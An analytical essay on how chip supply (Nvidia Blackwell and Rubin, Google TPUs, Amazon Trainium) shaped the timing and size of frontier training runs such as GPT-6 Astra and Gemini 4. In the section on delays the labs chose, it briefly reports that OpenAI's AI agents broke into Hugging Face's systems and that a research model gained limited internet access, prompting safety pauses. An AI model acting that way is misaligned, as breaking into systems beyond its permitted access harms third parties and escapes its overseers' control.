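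Nvidia has confirmed a design flaw, a low yield and a new mask. Analysts and unnamed sources reported the warping, the faulty bridges and the delay of three months or more. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* places the flaw in the processor die. That fits the mask change but doesn't rule out the packaging explanation, because both involve the die's contacts.

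### How many months did the fault cost?

Blackwell recovered faster than the August reports suggested:

| | Earlier plan | Forecast in August 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Blackwell GPUs | third quarter of 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 | early December 2024 |
| First GB200 racks | early November 2024 | first quarter of 2025 | due in the first week of December 2024 |
| Large sales | "a lot" of revenue in 2024 | first quarter of 2025 | $11.0 billion between late October 2024 and 26 January 2025 |

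TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* gives the early December date for Blackwell's release. The dates for the racks come from Culpium, which reported that the schedule had first slipped to January and then recovered. By these dates, the first GPUs were two to five months late and the first racks only about one month late. Three months seems a fair estimate of how long the fault delayed supply. The fault can explain at most five months, and that figure assumes that the shortage of CoWoS-L lines caused none of the delay.

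Blackwell was hardly late compared with the H100. The first H100 systems were due about seven months after the chip was announced, and Blackwell took between eight and nine months. Nvidia had planned a shorter wait for Blackwell, even though it was a more difficult product.

Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion in its first quarter of sales, 31% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) calls this the fastest product ramp in the company's history. At Nesov's estimate of $55,000 per GPU for a complete GB200 system, that is about 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, because some of the system's price goes to other suppliers. This was still far below the planned million a quarter, since a million GPUs for $11 billion would be only $11,000 each. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 116,000 GPUs, so 200,000 would be enough if a single lab had received most of them and could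 get them all working together.

A three-month slip in supply doesn't have to delay a training run by three months, because the lab can use older chips instead. Suppose a lab in July 2024 expected a Blackwell cluster in 120 days, with as many GPUs as its H100 cluster. By the waiting rule, it should have waited if its planned run would take more than 200 days on the H100s. The slip adds 90 days to the wait, which raises that threshold to 350 days. The fault gave labs a reason to do medium-sized runs on H100s right away, and delayed only runs too large for the H100s they had.

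Those largest runs also needed data centers to house the racks. Bisnow's *Nvidia Chip Delay Could Slow Big Tech’s AI Data Center Push* warned that the delay could disrupt plans to open very large data centers in early 2025. The fault delayed such a site by up to three months, but only if the building was ready before the chips.

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that nobody had finished a large training run on GB200 racks, 17 months after the announcement and about eight months after the first racks were due. Nvidia had fixed the fault before the racks were due, so the fault explains little of those eight months. In May 2025, Nvidia said on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Microsoft had deployed tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs and would go on to deploy hundreds of thousands of GB200s, with OpenAI as a key customer. Microsoft was only one of several large buyers, but its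 total was still small four months after Nvidia had sold roughly 200,000 of the GPUs. Part of the gap between sales and deployment arises because Nvidia sends its chips to other companies, which build and deliver the servers, so it can sell a GPU well before a lab has a rack to use.

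## The first large runs on Blackwell and the start of Vera Rubin

In 2026 OpenAI released several models trained at least partly on Blackwell, including one in September that was trained on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. We can use these models to test the second crux, whether the largest runs grew once the new chips arrived.

### Which models came first

OpenAI's earliest clear statement about training on Blackwell concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. The company said it designed the model for GB200 NVL72 racks and trained and served it on them. That leaves open how many racks it used and for which part of the training. A lab could truthfully say it trained a model on Blackwell even if it pretrained the model on H100s and used Blackwell only for post-training.

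The same doubt applies to GPT-5.5. On 11 March 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at Abilene, and the company announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026). According to *GPT 6*, an online log of OpenAI model news, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new pre-train", so it was more than an old model with extra post-training. But the release came only six weeks after Altman's remark, and GPT-4's training took about three months. If Altman meant GPT-5.5, Abilene was probably doing the last part of the training in March, and the earlier part could have run on H100s elsewhere.

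OpenAI would have needed the racks most for post-training. It charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, which suggests a larger model, and reinforcement learning on a large model is slow on eight-GPU servers.

Meta has used Blackwell for a much smaller run. Nvidia's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Spark Open, a programming model launched in October 2026, on GB300 racks. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. Even if Meta trained it on 100 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as Llama 3 405B, pretraining would come to

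6 × (42 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which is only slightly more than GPT-4's total. Meta clearly had working GB300 racks, but it didn't need them for a pretraining run of this size.

Elon Musk said in July 2025 that xAI's Colossus cluster had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, and that the first Blackwell GPUs at a second site, Colossus 2, would start going online within weeks. In January 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was operating and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. A gigawatt would supply about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.25 kilowatts each. Musk's announcement about the first Colossus apparently ran ahead of its power supply, so these numbers may not be reliable. They also describe hardware rather than a finished model, so we can't use them to date the first large Blackwell run.

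### GPT-6 Astra

The best candidate for the first large Blackwell run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI described it as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site is almost certainly Abilene. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Jensen Huang posted a figure of "~100K+" for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware and added that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GPU count, so the figure comes from spoken remarks and a social media post by OpenAI and Nvidia, which both benefit if the run sounds large.

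The units caused confusion here too. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) took Huang to mean 100,000 server racks, but that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw more than 12 gigawatts. "Grace Blackwell" could also mean superchip boards, which would double the number of GPUs to 200,000. But OpenAI and Brockman both said GPUs, and a company announcing its biggest run would be very unlikely to describe 200,000 GPUs as "more than 100,000".

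Brockman was also speaking only of OpenAI's own runs. The Chinese financial site that published 许's *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！OpenAI Astra背后是英伟达，40万张GPU即将上线* called Astra the first model trained on 100,000 GPUs in another headline, without limiting the claim to OpenAI. xAI probably trained a model on that many GPUs before OpenAI did. Musk had planned to use 100,000 H100s for Grok 3, though they may not all have had power. By mid-2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had far more than 100,000 GPUs, if Musk's count is right.

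The comparison is closer if it takes the speed of the chips into account. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs have a combined BF16 peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the other 200,000 GPUs in Colossus were as fast as H100s, the whole cluster had

200,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 + 30,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s

in July 2025. So xAI already had about as much peak speed in one place, mostly from older chips, 14 months before OpenAI released Astra. It would have been hard to use all of it for a single run, because the two kinds of GPU work at different speeds and the slower ones hold up the faster ones.

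OpenAI hasn't published the length of Astra's run, its utilization or its number format. Under the assumptions in the earlier example (100 days, 40% utilization and BF16), 100,000 Blackwell GPUs give 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 60 days at 30% would give 3.9 × 10^26, and one of 120 days at 45% would give 1.2 × 10^27. Training in FP8 could double any of these. These are outside estimates, and they may be too high if OpenAI's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, since utilization tends to be lower when a model is generating its own training data.

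### How long each chip took

The table shows the number of months from a chip's first shipments to the release of large models trained on it. For the H100 and GB200, first shipment means the month the first systems were due.

| Chip and first shipment | Model | Chips in the run | Release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, May 2020 | GPT-4 | 20,000 to 25,000 (leak) | March 2023 | 34 |
| H100, October 2022 | Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | July 2024 | 21 |
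| H100, October 2022 | GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 (estimate) | February 2025 | 28 |
| GB200, December 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex | unknown | February 2026 | 14 |
| GB200, December 2024 | GPT-6 Astra | more than 100,000 | September 2026 | 21 |

By this count, Blackwell took no longer than the H100 to lead to a large model, despite the 2024 design fault and the new kind of rack. Astra came out as long after the first GB200 racks as Llama 3 405B did after the first H100s, and Astra's training run was much larger. OpenAI's lag fell from 34 months to 28 and then to 21.

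The A100's lag depends heavily on how large a run must be to count. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model they had trained on A100s. Its training run was one of the largest of its time, though only about a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-4's. Counting it would cut the lag to 17 months.

Release dates also reflect the time a lab spends on a model after training. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI then waited about six months before launching it. Epoch AI's estimated dates for GPT-4.5 imply a gap of about five months. OpenAI's lags still fall when measured to the end of training, but by less, from 27 months for GPT-4 to about 23 for GPT-4.5 and at most 21 for Astra.

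The lag shrank with Blackwell, even though a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs is much harder to install than an eight-GPU server. This suggests that hardware was not the main cause of the lag and that the other preparations were going faster. Crusoe, for example, started building at Abilene before the first racks shipped, so that the building could be ready at about the time the chips arrived. OpenAI also had far more money in 2025 than in 2020.

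The spacing of the runs is better evidence for the chip view. First shipments of the three chips were 29 and 26 months apart. OpenAI's three runs ended roughly 25 and 23 months apart, and each used the next generation of chip. This pattern would fit if OpenAI waited for each new chip before its next big run, or if it attempted a big run every two years for other reasons and bought the best chip on sale each time. Three runs by one company are too few to tell which explanation is right.

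### More chips or faster ones?

The table splits each of OpenAI's two steps into one factor for the number of chips and another for their speed, as with Nesov's series of training systems earlier. The GPT-4.5 calculation uses 63,000 H100s, the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range, and the brackets show the results for the ends of that range. The last column compares the two factors on a logarithmic scale.

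| Step | More chips | Faster chips | Combined speed | Share from faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 2.5 times (1.6 to 4) | 3.2 times | 8 times | 56% (46 to 71%) |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 times (1 to 2.5) | 2.5 times | 4 times | 66% (50 to 100%) |

The faster chip therefore accounts for at least half of the second step, and would account for all of it if GPT-4.5 had already used 100,000 H100s. Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-4.5 could have used any number up to that.

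This differs from Nesov's projection. He expected the 2026 system to have four times as many chips as the 2024 system, with the better chip contributing 40% of the increase. The 400,000 GPUs that Huang said were coming online match the size of that system, but OpenAI trained Astra on roughly a quarter as many. The run used 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same fraction of the 4 × 10^27 that Nesov calculated for the full system.

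OpenAI could in principle have used about 250,000 H100s for Astra instead. At Nesov's system prices, they would have cost around $11 billion, compared with $5.5 billion for the Blackwell GPUs, and needed about 375 megawatts instead of 225. Colossus shows that a company could assemble nearly that many older GPUs by mid-2025. Blackwell halved the price and saved 150 megawatts, which can easily save a year for a lab that is short of powered buildings.

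### Did runs grow once Blackwell arrived?

OpenAI's largest run grew, but more slowly than before. GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4 and finished training about 25 months later, a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. Astra used about 3.3 times as much as GPT-4.5 and finished about 23 months after it, a rate of about 1.9-fold a year. If Astra trained in FP8 and GPT-4.5 in BF16, the second rate rises to 2.7-fold. Either way, both rates are well below the long-run trend of 4- to 5-fold a year.

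To stay on that trend after GPT-4.5, a training run would have needed around 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP by August 2026. That would have taken more than 500,000 Blackwell GPUs running for 100 days, which is more GPUs than Nesov expected Abilene to hold.

Nvidia was making enough chips. Its data center revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026 was $89 billion, according to 许. At $55,000 per GPU, that is about 1.6 million GPUs in three months, and Astra's run of 100,000 would have taken about 6% of them. Those 100,000 GPUs are as fast as about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI calculated for OpenAI as a whole.

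Brockman said OpenAI was still "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose between products, and gave its decision to cancel the video generator Sora as an example. This fits the second predicted outcome, in which training runs grow gradually along with the whole fleet of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, close to the growth rate of OpenAI's runs over that period.

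One striking coincidence supports the chip view. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, shows two straight lines fitted to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change came in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI said it had trained on GB200 racks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and renewed progress from GPT-5.3 onward.

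Bigger runs alone can't explain such a large fall in loss, though. On the fitted line, loss dropped by about 0.09 between February and September 2026. GPT-4.5 used 12 times GPT-4's compute, but its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. Astra's run was perhaps three times the size of GPT-4.5's, and each further multiplication of compute normally lowers loss by less than the last one. Better training methods must have caused much of the drop, as Kaplan argued for Anthropic's models. New racks may have helped OpenAI find those methods by speeding up its experiments.

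Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the new base model OpenAI released in April 2026 was no better at predicting text than one it had trained on H100s in 2024. If OpenAI had mainly been waiting for Blackwell to pretrain a stronger model, it made surprisingly little use of the chips in its first attempt.

These comparisons depend on a small test set taken from OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code would do better on it even if it had no other advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

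Prices are better evidence for the argument about memory than for the one about training speed. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5 at launch. Astra therefore costs users between a seventh and a third as much as GPT-4.5 did, though it was trained with perhaps three times as much compute. A price drop like this would follow from Nesov's argument that GB200 racks make large models cheaper to serve. But OpenAI keeps Astra's size secret, and it may have saved as much by using a smaller fraction of the parameters for each token.

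Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. It is unclear whether this has held, because the estimates for Astra fall on both sides of that figure.

Judging by OpenAI's experience, Blackwell made a larger training run affordable, though the model from that run came out 21 months after the first racks were due. The number of GPUs in the run seems to have depended on how many OpenAI could spare.

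### Vera Rubin as the next test

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and a new processor called Vera. In January 2026 Nvidia promised products from its partners in the second half of the year. Nvidia (2026) published the system's first training benchmarks on 16 November. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, the system was by then generally available from cloud companies, though that doesn't mean it was available in large numbers. Nvidia used at most 1,024 Rubin GPUs for the results it highlighted, compared with 10,240 GPUs for its largest GB300 entry, and said it was deploying the GB300 at massive scale.

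The benchmarks come from MLPerf Training, an industry contest that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. The table compares Rubin with the same number of GB300 GPUs. The last column applies the waiting rule to a lab that could replace every GB300 with a Rubin GPU.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Speed relative to GB300 | Longest worthwhile wait, 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
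| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2 times | 50 days |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 64 | 1.6 times | 37 days |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72 | 1.6 times | 37 days |
| Llama 2 fine-tuning, 70 billion | 72 | 1.5 times | 33 days |
| Qwen3.5 reinforcement learning, 397 billion | 64 | 1.4 times | 29 days |

The largest model, which most resembles a frontier model, sped up the most, training in 4.14 minutes on Rubin compared with 8.03 on the GB300s. Reinforcement learning sped up the least, which matters because labs now do so much of it.

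A test of a few minutes can't reveal much about reliability over a run of several months. Nvidia reports that Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but a run like Astra's would need about a hundred times as many.

Software should widen Rubin's lead. On paper, a Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov treats this difference as a bet by Nvidia that labs will pretrain in FP8. A lab that stays with BF16, as he now thinks Anthropic did for its Opus 4 models, would gain much less from Rubin. Early H100s also fell well short of their advantage on paper.

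Nvidia has also made the steps between generations smaller. In *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, its report on the previous MLPerf round, Nvidia says the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. Nvidia credits part of the speedup to a 4-bit format, which it has also used to pretrain its own 550-billion-parameter model. The waiting rule was based on one long wait for one large improvement. With a worthwhile upgrade roughly every year, a lab has less to lose by starting now, and the timing of its runs should depend less on any single chip.

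The GB200 introduced a new chip and a new kind of rack at the same time, so nobody can say for certain how much of the lag came from each. Rubin can help separate the two because its rack keeps the layout of the GB200 and GB300 racks. Data centers that house Blackwell racks already have the liquid cooling and experienced technicians, but they will need more power. Outside estimates put a Rubin rack at about 225 kilowatts and a GB300 rack at up to 180. If the new rack caused most of the GB200's lag, the first large Rubin run should follow first shipment noticeably sooner than the first large GB200 run did.

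Counting from October 2026, a lag of 14 months, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, would give a rough date of December 2027, and a lag of 21 months, as with Astra, would give July 2028. A model trained on 100,000 or more Rubin GPUs and released in the first half of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the view that every generation needs well over a year to become useful. If such models arrive only in late 2028, when Rubin GPUs have been plentiful for a year, a shortage of sites or spare chips would be the more likely explanation.

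The opposite case, an existing chip generation in a new rack, should come with Kyber. Nvidia designed this rack for Rubin Ultra, a later version of the chip, and planned to join 144 of the GPUs in one NVLink domain. Nesov wrote that Rubin Ultra would come out in 2027 but that Nvidia's customers wouldn't have enough of the racks until late 2028 or 2029. He based this on how long the GB200 took, which he doesn't consider unusual. SemiAnalysis has since reportedly forecast another delay, with the first Rubin Ultra GPUs shipping in a different rack. The date is uncertain because that account is second-hand.

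A late Kyber rack would probably delay serving very large models more than pretraining them. Nesov put the planned rack's memory at 150 terabytes, compared with about 20 for a Vera Rubin NVL72, and labs would want it for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The NVL72's GPUs can read all their memory in about 13 milliseconds, compared with 36 for a GB300, so a model that filled one rack could generate up to about 76 tokens a second for each user instead of 28. The NVL72 may be enough for the models that labs can train in 2027.

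### Delays the labs chose

The Rubin test assumes that a lab starts its next large run as soon as it has the hardware. This stopped being a safe assumption in the second half of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic began to hold back work on purpose.

OpenAI paused development after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI slowed its release in August to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Altman said the release took longer than he had hoped (The Next Web, 2026). On 18 August the company also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes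 a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

These measures affect different dates. Slowing a release lengthens the lag in the table but doesn't change the date of the run, so Astra's 21 months include some time unrelated to Blackwell. A pause in reinforcement learning delays post-training but may not affect pretraining. Only the September stop would have interrupted a pretraining run of OpenAI's next frontier model, and its 11 days would have lengthened a 100-day run by about a tenth.

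In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027. Nesov guesses that this run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. His earlier guess for a 2027 frontier run was 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, which would need twice as much hardware for the same length of time. When the model appears, outsiders will have trouble telling how much of its timing was due to chips and how much to caution.

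A lab can sometimes delay a run deliberately without finishing it any later. Suppose a lab postpones a 100-day run on GB300s by six weeks and can then use the same number of Rubin GPUs. If the Rubin GPUs are twice as fast, the run takes 50 days and the lab finishes after 92 days, eight days sooner than without the delay. If they are only 1.5 times as fast, the lab finishes after 109 days, nine days later than without the delay. A lab that already planned to wait for hardware could therefore pause for safety without losing time, and outsiders couldn't tell from its announcement whether it had given anything up. There is no sign that either company did this, and few labs could replace a whole cluster so early in a new generation.

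The pauses so far have lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, which is short compared with lags of 14 to 34 months. They make quarter-to-quarter comparisons less precise but shouldn't hide a half-year difference between Rubin and Blackwell. The best way to avoid the problem is to use the dates when the cluster was working and the run started instead of the release date, if the labs disclose them.

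Longer delays may follow if labs agree to limit their training runs. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss, since loss leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Under such limits, a lab with the Rubin GPUs, building and money for a larger run might still not be free to finish it.

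## What labs using Google and Amazon chips show

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a mix of Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips. Their training runs can therefore help settle the third crux, whether labs that use other chips scaled up at different times. If Nvidia's schedule determined the timing of the largest runs, Google and Anthropic had two chances to get ahead of labs that relied on Nvidia. H100s were scarce in 2023, and as late as August 2025 nobody had finished a large training run on GB200 racks.

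### TPUs and Trainium2

Amazon's counterpart to the TPU is Trainium, which its cloud division, AWS, rents to customers. The last column of the table gives the hardware formula's result for the largest group of chips connected by the maker's fastest links, assuming 40% utilization for 100 days.

| Chip | Announcement | Peak speed, BF16 | HBM per chip | Chips in a group | Run one group could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
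| TPU v4 | May 2021 | 0.28 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 32 GB | 4,096 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| TPU v5p | December 2023 | 0.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 95 GB | 8,960 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | May 2024 | 0.92 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 32 GB | 256 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | April 2025 | 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 192 GB | 9,216 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | 0.67 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 96 GB | 64 | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
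| Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack | March 2024 | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 186 GB | 72 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Google's chips improved about as fast as Nvidia's, but roughly a year later. Ironwood is 8.4 times as fast as the TPU v4 and came 47 months after it, while a Blackwell GPU is about 8 times as fast as an A100 and came 46 months after it. Google spread that gain over three new chips and Nvidia over two, so a lab using TPUs had less to gain from waiting for any one chip. The figures for the three newest TPUs come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

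Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025). Its cloud customers had to wait until November, when Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Ironwood ready for general availability* (2025) still described the launch as coming "soon". This wait of about seven months was the same as for the first H100 systems, although Google could use the chips itself before it sold them.

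A Trainium2 is only about two thirds as fast as an H100, so Nesov counts 300,000 of them as 200,000 H100s. But it is easy to install because it doesn't need liquid cooling. SemiAnalysis describes Amazon's Trainium2 sites as ordinary air-cooled buildings, identical to the ones AWS was building five years earlier. Trainium2 went on general sale in December 2024, the month the first GB200 racks were due.

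### How a TPU pod works

In an NVL72 rack, switches let every GPU exchange data directly with the other 71. Google instead connects each TPU to six neighbors, which is cheap enough to do for thousands of TPUs. It calls the resulting group a pod.

*TPU v4* (2023) describes Google's design. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4×4×4 cube, with short electrical cables between neighbors. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing links, 96 in all, which run through optical fibers to switches that use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. The two links at opposite ends of a row must go to the same switch, so the 96 links need 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for two fibers from each of 64 cubes, which together hold 4,096 chips.

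The result is a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, so a message that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. If the 4,096 chips form a grid of 16 × 16 × 16, no chip is more than 24 steps from any other. A torus works well for much of the communication in training, in which chips pass partial sums to their neighbors. It works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to whichever chips hold the right experts, because messages between distant chips take up links along the way.

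The mirrors also let operators replace a failed machine's cube with a spare elsewhere in the pod without moving a cable. Keeping spares leaves some chips idle. According to the same paper, when 0.5 to 1% of the host computers are down, a pod can run only three jobs of 1,024 chips instead of four. Data Center Dynamics, citing Google's own paper, reported that the company kept a few spare cubes in each pod for Gemini.

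Ironwood uses the same layout with 144 cubes. Each chip exchanges 1,200 gigabytes a second with its neighbors, compared with 1,800 for a Blackwell GPU, but the pod has 128 times as many chips as an NVL72 rack. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) gives the pod's total memory as 1.77 petabytes, about 130 times that of a GB200 rack. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra needed about 1,400 racks, and 12 Ironwood pods would have matched their peak speed.

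Google's large pods allow a check on Nesov's argument that labs limited model size until they had racks with enough memory to serve larger models. A model that made full use of 100,000 H100s in training would fit on three cubes of a TPU v4 pod, a 2021 design, so Google had less reason than OpenAI to avoid very large models. Yet Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's releases, includes no Ultra model from Gemini 2.0 onward. Ultra was the largest version of Gemini 1.0. If Google also preferred smaller models, memory was probably not the main reason, and the cost of serving hundreds of millions of users is a likelier one. However, Google doesn't publish model sizes, and a recent Pro model could be larger than the first Ultra.

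### Gemini and the H100 shortage

Google made a larger training run while Nvidia's customers were short of H100s. It announced in May 2023 that Gemini was in training and released the first versions that December. Google says it trained the Gemini family on its TPU v4 and the cheaper v5e, and used a large number of v4s in several data centers for Gemini Ultra. The v5e offered 2.3 times as much training per dollar as the v4, but Data Center Dynamics thought Google probably didn't have enough of them to train Ultra. Google also had to wait for large supplies of its newest chip, but it did not delay the run.

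Epoch AI's rough estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 times GPT-4's total. The number of TPU v4s that could do this in 100 days at 40% utilization is

5 × 10^25 ÷ (0.275 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 53,000

or 13 pods. That is at least twice as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a TPU v4 is slightly slower than an A100. If the estimate is about right, Google did what the chip view treats as impractical and got a larger run by connecting more chips of an old generation.

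Google's earlier runs on the same chip support this. PaLM, a language model it announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens using 6,144 TPU v4s. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, that is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Gemini Ultra came out 20 months later and used about 20 times as much compute on the same chip. Growth on Nvidia's A100 was similar, with GPT-4's run using about 25 times as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG's. Both increases are much larger than the two- or threefold speedup from a new chip. But both started from clusters of a few thousand chips, and a 20-fold increase is harder for a lab that already has 100,000.

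Google also had the advantage of owning its TPU v4 chips before the shortage began. A lab that wanted 53,000 more accelerators in mid-2023 would have depended on the same packaging lines as everyone else, whichever brand it chose.

### Later Gemini models

Google has named the chips for most later Gemini models but not how many it used:

| Model | First release | Training chips, according to Google |
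|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 (announcement) | TPU v4, several data centers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | several 4,096-chip TPU v4 pods |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Trillium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | TPUs, generation not named |

Google hasn't always trained newer models on newer chips. It trained Gemini 2.5 on the v5p even though it had already used the newer Trillium for Gemini 2.0. A v5p has three times as much memory as a Trillium chip and its pods are 35 times as large, which may have mattered more than speed.

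Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states only that the company trained the model on TPUs and did not build it from an earlier model. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, three months before Google announced its Ironwood TPU. This hints that Google pretrained the model on an older chip, though it could have been using Ironwood internally before the announcement.

In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the next generation of frontier models needed a much larger base model and that Google was putting substantial resources into training one, Gemini 4, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026). Google was behind at the time. Southern (2026), in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*, noted that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still delayed and that Pichai had named coding as a weakness.

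Google announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on 30 September 2026, 27 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both models came from unusually large runs, though the two companies use different chips. Competition could explain the close timing, since neither company wanted to be without a larger model for long. Hardware could also explain it, because by the end of 2025 Google had Ironwood and OpenAI had GB200 racks, both much faster than what came before. However, we can't say whether Google used Ironwood to train Gemini 4, and Google Cloud at first promoted the chip as built for inference.

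### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

When Anthropic expanded its use of Google's TPUs in October 2025, it said that it also used Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and that Amazon was its primary training partner. It hasn't said which chips it used for which Claude model.

Anthropic's first very large cluster was Amazon's Project Rainier. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that AWS announced the project in December 2024 and had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running less than a year later, with more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. The cluster was in use by 29 October 2025, when Constellation Research published *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic*. Amazon expected Claude to be on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. Semafor reported that it already was, which conflicts with the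 AWS figure and may have confused the target with the number of chips then running.

Half a million Trainium2 chips have a combined BF16 peak of 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than the 2.5 × 10^20 of the 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Astra's run. In 100 days at 40% utilization they could do

500,000 × 0.667 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Ten months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic's main supplier had enough chips running for a larger training run. If chips had been the only constraint, Anthropic could have started such a run first.

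Anthropic apparently didn't do the largest training run that Rainier allowed. It disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under a tenth of what Rainier could have done. Nesov guesses that the larger Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which 130,000 Trainium2 chips could do in 100 days.

The rest may have been busy because, according to Semafor, most of Rainier's chips served users. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evenings and paused the runs during the day, when demand rose. At ten hours a day, a run that needs 100 full days of training takes 240 days. That schedule makes sense for experiments or post-training on idle chips, but it is a poor way to do a frontier pretraining run. The pattern fits the explanation that labs had few chips to spare, whichever company made them.

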